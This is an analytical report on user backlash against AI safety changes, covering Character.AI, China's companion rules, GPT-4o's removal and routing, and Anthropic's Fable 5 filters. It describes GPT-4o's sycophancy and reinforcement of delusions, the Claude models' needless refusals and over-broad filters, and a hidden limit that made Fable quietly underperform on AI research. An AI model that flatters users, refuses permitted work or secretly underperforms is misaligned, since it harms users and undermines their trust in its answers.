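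Character.ai's finances suggest that the ban did not cause its bankruptcy. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. According to the company's court filings, legal costs contributed, but the business was unsustainable even without them (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). The Chinese technology site ifanr, citing Reuters, put the company's losses at $8 million to $9 million a month, with about 12 million monthly users (*当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去*, 2026, "When an AI companion company dies").

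That is a loss of roughly 70 cents per user per month. The company pays for the computing power behind every reply, so a teenager who chatted for hours without subscribing may well have cost it more than they brought in, even without counting lawsuits. If so, closing the chat to minors was financially much easier than taking romance away from Replika's subscribers. The company would still have lost some teenagers who would later have paid as adults.

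It is unclear whether the ban reduced harm. The evidence from before the ban consists of individual cases, some of them terrible, which don't show how common harm was. Suicide is also rare enough that even a real fall among the app's teenage users would be hard to detect. Sleep, hours of use and moves to other companion apps would be easier to study, and Character.AI was well placed to record at least hours of use. Without such data, researchers can't distinguish teenagers who gave up chatbots from those who moved to a service with weaker protections.

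### China makes emotional dependence a regulated harm

China's rule goes further than the other two restrictions because it treats emotional dependence as a harm in itself, for adults as well as children. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued it on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. It covers services for the public that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. It doesn't cover customer service, work assistants or educational tools unless they involve such interaction.

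Several of the rule's 32 articles deal with dependence (complete Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026)). Article 8 forbids providers to cater to users so excessively that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships, which comes close to a legal ban on harmful sycophancy. Article 10 forbids providers to design services with the goal of replacing social contact or inducing addiction, and requires them to be able to warn users about excessive dependence.

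Article 18 requires providers to clearly remind users that they are talking to an AI whenever the provider notices signs of dependence, and to give a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the two-hour reminder as a measure for people who already seem dependent, but in City-Yuwa's text it applies to everyone. Article 14 bars providers from offering anyone under 18 a virtual partner or relative, and requires a parent's consent before they offer any other human-like service to a child under 14.

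These articles don't ban companions for adults. Article 6 even encourages providers to expand companion services for older people in an orderly way. Yet the largest companies removed user-made characters for everyone. Tencent removed them from its assistant, Yuanbao, on 30 June. In July, ByteDance and Alibaba removed them from Doubao and Qwen, which had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*.

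The rule's vagueness probably explains much of this. It doesn't define when an emotional interaction becomes "continuing", and Just Security notes that it leaves much of the judgement to the companies. A company would struggle to prove that someone who talks to a character for hours every day has not become dependent on it. The maximum fine of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) is tiny for firms of this size, but regulators can also order a company to stop offering a service, and app stores must act against apps that break the rules. ByteDance had little reason to run that risk for one feature of an app with hundreds of millions of users.

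The companies may have had commercial reasons too. Doubao told users only that it was making a "product adjustment". Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, an article in the state-run Global Times, quote an industry observer who thought the companies also wanted to spend less on features with limited commercial prospects. Stanciuc (2026), in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*, reports that some users suspected the government hoped to raise the birth rate. The rule doesn't state that aim, though its concern for people's real relationships may have encouraged the suspicion.

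Companies had three months to prepare for the rule but gave their users much less notice. Doubao announced on 3 July that it would remove the characters on 15 July. Qwen announced a day later that it would remove its human-like characters on 10 July, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026). The rule requires providers to give notice before closing a service but sets no minimum period.

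Once the characters had gone, Doubao let users export their conversations until 15 October, when it would delete the data, and offered to move characters to Maoxiang, a companion app that ByteDance also owns. But Qwen's users lost their earlier conversations when the feature was removed. Exporting a chat history is only a partial remedy because, as ifanr pointed out, it preserves what a character has said but not how it would answer next, which depends on the model, the memory system and the safety settings all continuing to run.

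Two women who spoke to Sixth Tone for *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) show why the users' grief is hard to interpret. Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate student, had talked to a video game character for more than five hours a day and credited him with pulling her out of a spiral of self-doubt. She understood that the company had to follow the rules but thought that, by shutting the chatbot down so abruptly, it ignored what users had put into the relationship.

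The other woman, Chen, had built a character based on her former boyfriend, using recordings of his voice. She exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it in about eight months, or roughly 140 a day. She said this became an addiction and made her cling to the past. She was also grief-stricken when the character disappeared. She joined a group defending users' rights and paid for a new version of it on another platform, but it never felt the same. She said she would gladly pay Doubao to bring the feature back.

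Chen's case fits the regulators' worry very closely, yet she fought the shutdown harder than Li did. Distress at losing a companion is therefore poor evidence that the companion was good for someone, but it is also poor evidence of harm, because people grieve for good relationships too. Some parents whose young children had been using companions heavily, however, were relieved.

Some users went elsewhere. Maoxiang was the obvious alternative, but it runs on separate servers from Doubao, and users doubted that their characters would survive the move. Smaller companion apps also kept running. Chinese media reported that Maoxiang already had a system to limit addiction, but its privacy policy still said only that it "may" check ages. Its mode for minors is strict, offering only four characters, all teachers or tutors, but children can avoid it by registering with an adult's phone number or identity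 number.

A 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in seven Chinese provinces found that over 20% tended to rely on AI instead of thinking for themselves, and a similar share preferred chatting with AI to talking with real people. This is some evidence about dependence before the rule, but the survey covered AI in general, did not include adults, and did not measure what the shutdowns changed. The rule may not produce better figures. Companies with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must file safety assessments that include users' ages and time spent, but Just Security points out that emotional dependence is not a separate category. If a company reported that people were spending fewer hours on its app, that figure would not show whether they were less dependent or had just moved to another app.

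The shutdowns may also have removed some benefits. Just Security cites research finding that even short conversations with a chatbot can ease loneliness, especially among the most isolated older adults. China has 323 million people aged 60 or over, and more than half of them live without their children at home. The rule prescribes dependence warnings and regular reminders of time spent for adults, and these measures would have kept that benefit for many older people while also addressing overuse.

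### Why Replika gave in

Italy's order covered only Italian data, so in most of the world no authority prevented Replika from reversing its decision, and users could get what they wanted by persuading Kuyda. ByteDance could not repeal the rule, however much its users complained. It could make the change easier for them, which is roughly what the export period and the move to Maoxiang did.

Character.AI also made its own decision, but while facing lawsuits from bereaved families. If it had let teenagers back in and another had died, lawyers could have used its own announcement as proof that it knew the danger. Announcing a safety change publicly can make it legally riskier to reverse, at least when someone is in a position to sue.

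The affected users also differed in how much they were worth to the companies as customers. Replika removed something that adults were paying for. Character.AI restricted minors, many of whom probably paid nothing, and their parents were more likely to support the ban than to cancel a subscription over it. Doubao's characters were apparently free and a small part of a huge app. Chen was willing to pay, but ByteDance did not offer a paid option.

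Replika and Character.AI could both have undone their changes quickly. Replika had kept its earlier version and only had to add a switch. In China, the deletion date set a deadline for the protest. ByteDance could relaunch the feature later, but it could not restore deleted conversations that users had not saved.

Replika's users could have downloaded another chatbot, but that meant abandoning the relationship they were trying to save. In Hirschman's terms, exit was nearly useless to them, so they relied on voice, or protest. Chinese users lost their characters whether they stayed or left, and some found at least a rough copy elsewhere, so they had less reason to keep protesting. Switching apps also weakened the safety case for the restrictions, because someone who moves from a large company's app to a small one with fewer protections may end up worse off.

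Nearly all of these circumstances favoured a reversal at Replika, so the three episodes can't show which mattered most. An earlier dispute at Character.AI helps a little. Tong reported that the company also removed pornographic content from its app at around the time of Replika's change, and that its users also demanded it back. It denies ever having supported such content, and it kept its filter. No regulator had forced it to, so freedom to reverse a change can't be enough to explain a reversal. Each company's decision suited the people funding it. Replika got part of its income from subscriptions that included romance, while Character.AI was raising more than $200 million from investors, many of whom avoid anything connected with pornography.

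## What did OpenAI concede over GPT-4o?

OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of removing it in August 2025, much as Replika had given its users back what it removed. In February 2026, OpenAI removed the model again and, like Character.AI, did not reverse the decision. Between the two removals, it diverted some messages away from GPT-4o and made newer models friendlier, so whether GPT-4o was on the menu is a poor guide to what its users won.

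Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts on X that used the protest hashtag #Keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. They came from only 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten posts each. Posting jumped in August and peaked around the model's retirement in February. OpenAI gave way to the August protest but not to the February one, which was larger, at least on X.

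### August 2025: GPT-4o goes and comes back

*The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes the release notes in which OpenAI listed eight older models it would retire when GPT-5 launched. Consumers lost access to the old models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5, and GPT-5 answered when they reopened GPT-4o conversations. Developers could still use the old models through OpenAI's API. According to Wu, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

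Some users who complained had lost a way of working. Others suspected that GPT-5 was automatically sending their questions to cheaper models. A third group felt the loss personally. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression, and called its removal "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history".

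The next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on Reddit that Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back and that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August every paying user had GPT-4o in the menu by default, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Paying users could also switch on several other old models, though OpenAI kept the expensive GPT-4.5 for its top plan. Altman also raised the limits on GPT-5's slower, more thorough reasoning mode and said ChatGPT would start showing which model was answering.

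Free users got none of the old models back. As a safety measure, the paywall had the same weakness as Replika's sign-up date, since paying for a chatbot doesn't show that someone can use it safely. The paywall greatly reduced the number of people with access, but it gave anyone who had come to depend on GPT-4o a strong reason to subscribe.

Altman said that people's attachment to particular models seemed stronger than their attachment to earlier technologies, but the mistake he admitted was suddenly withdrawing models that people depended on in their workflows. He did not say that OpenAI had been wrong to want to retire GPT-4o.

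Safety was one of OpenAI's motives for removing GPT-4o in August, but the speed of the reversal suggests that it wasn't a very strong one. Within about a day, the company agreed to restore the model for paying users and said usage would decide its future. OpenAI evidently did not think GPT-4o was dangerous enough to refuse, though this doesn't mean the safety reason was a pretext, since a company can abandon a sincere aim under pressure.

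Some independent evidence suggests that the replacement was safer. In October 2025 the advocacy group Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared GPT-4o and GPT-5, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, and it gave advice suited to the particular condition instead of a generic reply that only offered a crisis line. It still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Like OpenAI's own clinical comparison, this one came too late to show how safe GPT-5 was in August.

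### September 2025: the router overrides the menu

OpenAI announced on 2 September that it would route some sensitive messages to another model, but most subscribers seem to have missed the announcement. According to the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), users worked out between 25 and 28 September that another model was answering some messages meant for GPT-4o. Nick Turley confirmed this on 27 September.

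Safety routing took back part of what OpenAI had conceded in August. Subscribers who used GPT-4o to brainstorm plots would rarely have noticed, but someone who used it for comfort after a bereavement could be switched to another model in the conversations they were paying for. Routing appealed to OpenAI because it targeted the conversations in which GPT-4o had done the most damage. Withdrawing the model entirely would also have taken it away from people whose chats didn't have the problem.

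One of the campaigners' two good complaints was about honesty. In August, Altman had promised to show people which model was answering, but in September users had to ask to find out. The campaign adds that OpenAI's status page reported normal service throughout. A subscriber who picks one model from a menu and gets another without a visible notice has reason to feel cheated, even if the substitute gives better answers.

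They also complained that the router reacted to far more than distress. The campaign cites an analysis in which any personal language, or any request for the model to play a persona, could trigger it. This is plausible because such detectors produce many false positives.

The campaign's own survey is decent evidence that routing made life harder for some disabled people, but poor evidence of how many. It surveyed 604 people, and 79% of those who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid reported that routing made it harder or impossible to use. However, the survey was run by people campaigning to save the model, and probably reached mostly those who agreed with them. Of the same accessibility users, 47% reported that their therapists viewed their use of GPT-4o positively, and none reported a therapist who viewed it negatively. It is hard to believe the same is true of GPT-4o's users in general.

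A new petition asked OpenAI to stop passing off other models as GPT-4o. Turley explained the routing system publicly, but OpenAI kept using it, according to 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) ("Eight months after its removal, the campaign to save GPT-4o is still going"), an article on a Chinese news portal. The campaign claims that OpenAI extended routing to all conversations with another old model, GPT-4.1, on 10 November.

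### October 2025: Altman promises to loosen the restrictions

In mid-October Altman announced that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax its restrictions in most cases. ChatGPT could act like a friend again. Customers could choose a personality, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and Altman promised that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations.

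After GPT-5's release, OpenAI's safety team had analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. Another 0.15%, about 1.2 million people on the same base, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures describe the state of the users, not the quality of the answers they received, so they don't contradict Altman's claim of mitigation, but they do show how many people a small error in the new policy could affect.

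Researchers at the MIT Media Lab tested GPT-5 in simulated mental health crises and found it significantly better than its predecessor, though it still faltered when the simulated user described feeling addicted to a chatbot. The evidence for Altman's claim was therefore stronger for acute crises than for dependence, which a friendlier ChatGPT was most likely to make worse. A warmer tone wouldn't necessarily increase dependence, particularly if OpenAI is right that it can train warmth separately from flattery, but nobody outside the company had tested that when Altman made the announcement.

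According to the campaign, Altman went further in a livestream on 29 October, saying OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o" and answering "Yes" when a user asked whether adults would get the old models back without rerouting. The campaigners now call this a deliberate deception to stop people cancelling before the holidays. The first remark doesn't support that, since OpenAI could have had no plans in October and made some by January. The "Yes" is harder to excuse, because OpenAI was still working on a version of ChatGPT for adults when it announced GPT-4o's retirement three months later. People who had kept paying because of that answer never got what Altman had promised.

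### February 2026: the second removal

On 18 November 2025, OpenAI told developers that it would remove *chatgpt-4o-latest*, the API's copy of the GPT-4o version then running in ChatGPT, on 17 February 2026. According to the campaign, a spokesperson said at the time that there was no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. On 29 January, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

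That gave individual users 15 days' notice, while developers had been given three months. OpenAI also let business, enterprise and education customers keep GPT-4o in their Custom GPTs, chatbots they had set up for particular tasks, until 3 April, 64 days after the announcement. The people most likely to have a personal bond with the model got the shortest notice. The August promise of "plenty of notice" didn't specify a period, but few subscribers who read it would have expected two weeks. Platformer had argued at the time that labs should allow at least several months, except where a model posed a risk of catastrophic harm.

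In its announcement, OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o in August because some paying users preferred its warmth and needed more time to move work such as "creative ideation". It said their feedback had "directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2", which it released in November and December. These models had better personalities and gave more help with creative ideas, and users could choose a base style such as "Friendly" or adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI considered the transition finished because these improvements were in place and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

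The campaigners attacked the 0.1% figure. Fortune (2026) took it as a share of about 100 million daily users, or roughly 100,000 people. According to the Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, it could mean hundreds of thousands, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would be 800,000. Most daily or weekly users could not have chosen GPT-4o because they didn't pay. If one user in twenty subscribed, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. According to a petition that went online on 2 February, ChatGPT also kept switching people to GPT-5, so anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to reselect it by hand.

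Both objections are fair, and together they show that the figure understates how much GPT-4o mattered to the people who could use it. They don't show that it was popular, since even on the more generous calculation, about 98% of subscribers used something else on a given day. The figure is close to Replika's "low single-digit percent" and, like it, doesn't measure how much each user stood to lose.

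The campaign demanded that OpenAI restore access, publish the model and apologise by the end of 12 February, or face mass subscription cancellations. An older petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT, started in April 2025, passed 21,000 signatures, according to Entrepreneur. OpenAI retired the model on schedule. There seems to be no reliable count of the people who cancelled.

OpenAI's staff made the dispute more bitter. In November, a technical staff member who posts as Roon had called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. According to the campaign, another employee advertised a "4o Funeral Celebration" on a San Francisco beach the day after the retirement announcement. The campaigners also published what they believed were new hidden instructions telling GPT-4o to present the move to a newer model as positive and safe. Chatbots sometimes invent such instructions when users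 ask for them, so a screenshot is not enough to prove this claim. If the instructions were real, OpenAI was using people's trust in GPT-4o to get them to accept its removal, which may have made the change easier for some of them but was not frank.

Roon's post is some evidence of motive. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that Roon later apologised for the wording but stood by the argument that GPT-4o's training had made it prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions. One employee's opinion isn't company policy, but it agrees with the Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources, who added that officials preferred to move people to safer models. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* treats the difficulty of containing GPT-4o's harm as central to the decision, and declining use as the official reason.

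OpenAI left GPT-4o with companies and universities for seven weeks after taking it from individuals. It may have thought the model less dangerous in those settings, since the known harms came mostly from long private conversations and people are unlikely to confide in a company's Custom GPT for drafting contracts. It may equally have wanted to avoid annoying its larger customers. The February removal still looks like a safety change made partly for commercial reasons, as the August one was. By February, though, OpenAI had tried routing for more than four months, and if its officials still found the harm hard to contain, they had a better reason to remove the whole model than they'd had in August.

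### What #Keep4o asked for next

On 28 February more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. They brought signs and several hundred paper cranes, and put up messages from users about how GPT-4o had helped them in daily life. The article on 凤凰网 describes the model's restoration in August 2025 as the campaign's only victory. It reports that users first wanted the model back, then in September wanted OpenAI to stop substituting other models for it. By February many were asking for the *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone with enough computing power can use to run it.

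The petition of 2 February proposed releasing the weights for non-commercial research only. At the end of July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked OpenAI to release the March 2025 version under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use. The coalition pointed out that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy in August 2024. If OpenAI was not ready to publish the weights, the coalition asked it at least to promise not to delete them. In October, a campaigner called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI release the trained model but keep its data and methods secret. BlueBeba complained that OpenAI considered the model obsolete enough to retire but too valuable to release.

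*Open Source GPT-4o*, a petition on behalf of neurodivergent users, describes the model as assistive technology under American disability law and encourages supporters to file complaints with the Department of Justice. It also cites Elon Musk's company xAI, which has published the weights of two older Grok models.

凤凰网 presents all this as a list of shrinking demands. Releasing the weights would cost OpenAI the least, since it would no longer have to run the model for anyone, but it would be the largest concession on safety. While GPT-4o was in ChatGPT, OpenAI could route sensitive messages elsewhere, retrain the model or withdraw it. It could do none of this with copies of the weights held by other people, and nobody could take those copies back.

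The 2024 risk ratings don't address that worry, because they cover hacking, weapons and models that act on their own, while the dispute over GPT-4o is about flattery and dependence. They also predate the version that the coalition wants. When OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update, it went back to a version from late March. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described "the last couple of" updates, including the March one, as too sycophantic. The coalition is therefore probably asking for a version that Altman had already criticised as too flattering.

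Promising not to delete the weights would be far safer. OpenAI could store them without letting anyone talk to the model, and still give researchers supervised access later. Anthropic had already promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models. OpenAI had not replied to either request by 11 October 2026.

Support for open weights is also thin. The February petition had 472 signatures by then, compared with 23,930 for the older one asking OpenAI to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT. A user who wants to talk to GPT-4o on a phone gains little from the weights unless somebody else runs the model as a service, because running it takes a rack of expensive computers.

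### The developers' versions close too

OpenAI kept some versions of GPT-4o available through the API after February, but they were slightly different from the model people were mourning. Developers can use *snapshots*, dated versions that OpenAI leaves unchanged, but the newest GPT-4o snapshot is from November 2024. In March 2025, OpenAI announced plans to make a snapshot of the improved ChatGPT version too, but according to Wu it never did. When *chatgpt-4o-latest* closed on 17 February, four days after the retirement, individual users lost the last official way to reach GPT-4o as it had been in 2025.

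OpenAI is now retiring the older snapshots as well. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists the first GPT-4o, from 13 May 2024, among the models due to close that day, and Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era* ("End of an era"), confirms that the shutdown went ahead. On 14 October OpenAI announced on its deprecations page that it will close the two remaining snapshots of the main text model on 14 January 2027. It recommends a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, in their place.

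OpenAI gave three months' notice of the January shutdown. On the same page, it promises developers at least six months for generally available models, "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter period. A developer on OpenAI's forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice".

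That silence is weak evidence that OpenAI is using the safety exception, and on what is known so far, the January closure doesn't count as a safety change. OpenAI is closing GPT-4.1 and the small versions of both models on the same day, although the known complaints of emotional harm centre on GPT-4o. This looks like the routine retirement of a generation of old models. OpenAI also tells developers that some of them may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. A company rushing to withdraw a dangerous model would be unlikely to offer that, at least without conditions.

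### The ledger

| What users wanted | What OpenAI gave | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o back in ChatGPT, August 2025 | Access for paying users within days | Restored, then withdrawn after six months |
| Warning before another removal | A promise of "plenty of notice" | 15 days for individuals, 64 for organisations' Custom GPTs |
| An end to safety routing | An explanation and, by the campaign's account, a promise of unrouted old models for adults | Held: routing continued |
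| A warmer ChatGPT | A friendlier GPT-5, a choice of personalities, controls for warmth and enthusiasm | GPT-5's cooler tone diluted |
| GPT-4o kept after February 2026 | Older snapshots for developers | Held in ChatGPT; last text snapshots due to close in January 2027 |
| Open weights, or a promise not to delete them | No reply by October 2026 | Held |

OpenAI's most generous concessions were ones it could later reverse. It could remove GPT-4o from the menu again, and Altman never specified how much notice "plenty" meant. The friendlier style has lasted longer because OpenAI built it into newer models and into the settings around them, which can outlast any particular model. GPT-5.1, which Altman had presented as the personality update that users wanted, left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after its launch.

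OpenAI says its later models kept GPT-4o's warmth and its help with creative work. The campaigners disagree. They found GPT-5.1 colder and more "managed", and say GPT-5.2 refuses requests in a tone of false sympathy. Users told Fortune that GPT-5.2 felt different partly because OpenAI had added guardrails to spot health problems and discourage close relationships with the chatbot. One of them wrote that every model can say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it.

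OpenAI wanted to reassure customers that they would lose nothing they valued, and the campaigners wanted to prove that nothing could replace GPT-4o, so both had reason to exaggerate. But neither disputes that the newer models discourage intense emotional bonds more than GPT-4o did, which OpenAI counts as an improvement. If the campaigners are right about how the new models feel to use, their disappointment is some evidence that OpenAI kept the core of the safety change while conceding on tone. It isn't proof, because a model can seem cold to someone who misses GPT-4o and still flatter everyone else. Running the same tests for flattery and emotional reliance on GPT-4o and each of its successors, with both the default and "Friendly" personalities, would show how much of the old behaviour came back with the warmth.

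Users are also growing fond of GPT-4o's successors. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, some users called the news "painful" and thought its replacement, GPT-6.2, was inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). They may have found in GPT-5.6 some of what others had loved in GPT-4o, or they may just have got used to it.

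## Do professional users resist safety filters in the same way?

Programmers, security researchers, biologists and writers also protest when a lab restricts a model, but their usual complaint is lost work. Many have an *instrumental dependency*, meaning they rely on a particular model because they have built their work around it. They say that a filter has mistaken an ordinary task for a dangerous one, and they can often show the blocked request as proof. A lab can address these complaints by narrowing the filter without removing it.

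### What a stricter filter costs

Because dangerous requests are rare, most of the requests that even a fairly accurate filter blocks are harmless. The filter blocks any request whose danger score is above a set threshold. If the lab lowers the threshold, the filter misses fewer dangerous requests but blocks more harmless work.

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are dangerous and 999,900 are harmless. The filter blocks 95 of the dangerous requests and misses five. It also blocks about 5,000 harmless requests, or about 53 for each dangerous one it blocks.

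The table compares that setting with a looser and a stricter one. All the figures are invented.

| Setting | Dangerous requests caught, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked, of 999,900 | Harmless blocked per dangerous one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 12.5 |
| Middle | 95 | 5,000 (0.5%) | 53 |
| Strict | 99 | 20,000 (2%) | 202 |

Moving the threshold from loose to middle stops 15 more dangerous requests and blocks 4,000 more harmless ones, or about 267 for each dangerous request stopped. Moving it from middle to strict stops only four more and blocks about 3,750 harmless requests for each. Blocking that many might be justified to keep help from someone building a biological weapon, but it would be absurd to do so to prevent a crude joke. The lab can avoid this tradeoff only by building a filter that better distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones, which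 takes much longer than moving a threshold.

An average error rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked most often. If security professionals send 2% of the million requests but receive three-quarters of the false positives, the middle setting wrongly blocks nearly one in five of their requests. The lab can accurately report an error rate of 0.5% even though the tool keeps failing for these professionals.

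### From cautious models to cautious filters

Early complaints were mostly about behavior the model had learned in training. Gizmodo remarked on Anthropic's caution in the headline of a 2023 article, *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version*, and users of Claude 2.1, released that November, complained that it refused harmless requests. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that earlier Claude models had often refused unnecessarily and said the new ones were much less likely to. Because the refusals were learned, Anthropic had no filter threshold to adjust, so the correction came with a new generation of models.

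Writers seem to encounter refusals by the model itself more often than separate filters, though there is little evidence about writers' experiences. According to the website AI Productivity, Claude sometimes declines to write a villain's dialogue and refuses a request one day that it answers the next. This inconsistency is harder for a novelist to plan around than a strict rule.

The largest recent dispute began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time. Separate filters checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. They sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. Anthropic said it had deliberately made the filters cautious, that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that it would narrow them as soon as possible.

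Security researchers soon gave examples of requests the filter blocked. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, wrote that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post, according to SC Media. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that just asking Fable to write secure code set off the filter.

Anthropic did not dispute that such requests were harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company blocks a "safety margin" of probably innocent requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and that it made Fable's margin much larger than any before. The company blocked almost all biology questions at launch for the same reason. Anthropic said the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months.

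Some of the blocks that professionals call errors are therefore deliberate. When a filter blocks a virologist's research question, it may be working exactly as Anthropic intended, because the same answer could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Better training can fix a filter that blocks a student's homework question, whether by mistake or because the question falls within its safety margin, but it would not help the virologist, who needs Anthropic to change its rule or make an exception.

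Anthropic was also under pressure to be stricter. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning of a reported way to bypass its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. The model returned on 1 July with a new filter, which Anthropic admitted flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Programmers had been asking for less strict filtering, but they lacked the government's power to take the model off the market.

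Anthropic made corrections later in the summer. On 7 August it announced that it had rewritten the biology filter's rules with expert advice and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Patients asking about lab results benefited most, but Fable still passed professional questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5, also released that summer, triggered its cybersecurity filter less often than Fable did. Fable 5.1, released in early September, had about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session.

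Part of that 60% came from a change in policy rather than better accuracy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the company now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write the code that exploits them, so some requests it used to block on purpose are now allowed. Anthropic did not publish how many dangerous requests the old and new versions of either filter missed. It said the biology filter still "generally" caught harmful requests, but without those figures outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better accuracy and how much from accepting more risk.

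It is also unclear how much of this the complaints caused. Anthropic promised on launch day to narrow the filters, before anyone outside had much chance to object. It also had a commercial reason to narrow them, since Fable scored zero on some benchmark tasks that triggered a filter. But Anthropic presented the September changes partly as a response to customers' feedback, so the complaints may have sped up the changes or helped Anthropic decide what to change first.

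### The limit that Anthropic hid

Protest had a much clearer effect on another of Fable's restrictions. Anthropic had mentioned in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a document of safety disclosures, that Fable would give weaker help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Users would not know that the help was weaker. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

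AI researchers found the passage within hours. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for AI research while weakening it for everyone else. By the next day the company had apologised and agreed to make the restriction visible.

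Anthropic warned that the reversal might lead to more false positives for users. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that a visible filter has to be robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can aim at a narrower target and catch very few harmless requests.

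The critics were still right to insist. A user who knows that Fable is sometimes deliberately made to underperform has a reason to doubt any disappointing answer about AI, so the damage extends well beyond 0.03% of traffic. Users also can't report false positives they can't see, so outsiders had no way to check Anthropic's claim that there were few. OpenAI's subscribers had made a similar complaint, with less success, about the quiet rerouting of emotional conversations.

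Anthropic kept the restriction but now openly sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Fortune (2026) reported two reasons: the company's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing AI systems, and it did not want foreign adversaries to catch up with the United States. The first reason is commercial. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this kind of refusal, and making the restriction visible did not address Howard's objection.

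### Verified access

Labs can also offer *verified access*, which gives vetted professionals a model with looser filters in their field while everyone else keeps the stricter version. This changes the odds in the calculation above. If only one request in a million from verified hospital researchers is dangerous, nearly every request of theirs that the filter flags is a false alarm, and the lab can relax the filter for them at little risk.

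OpenAI set up such a scheme before most of the complaints arrived. On 5 February 2026 Sam Altman announced a pilot called Trusted Access, along with $10 million in credits for cyber defence, according to SQ Magazine. The pilot accompanied GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI warned that its automated monitors might affect developers and security professionals while it adjusted the monitoring.

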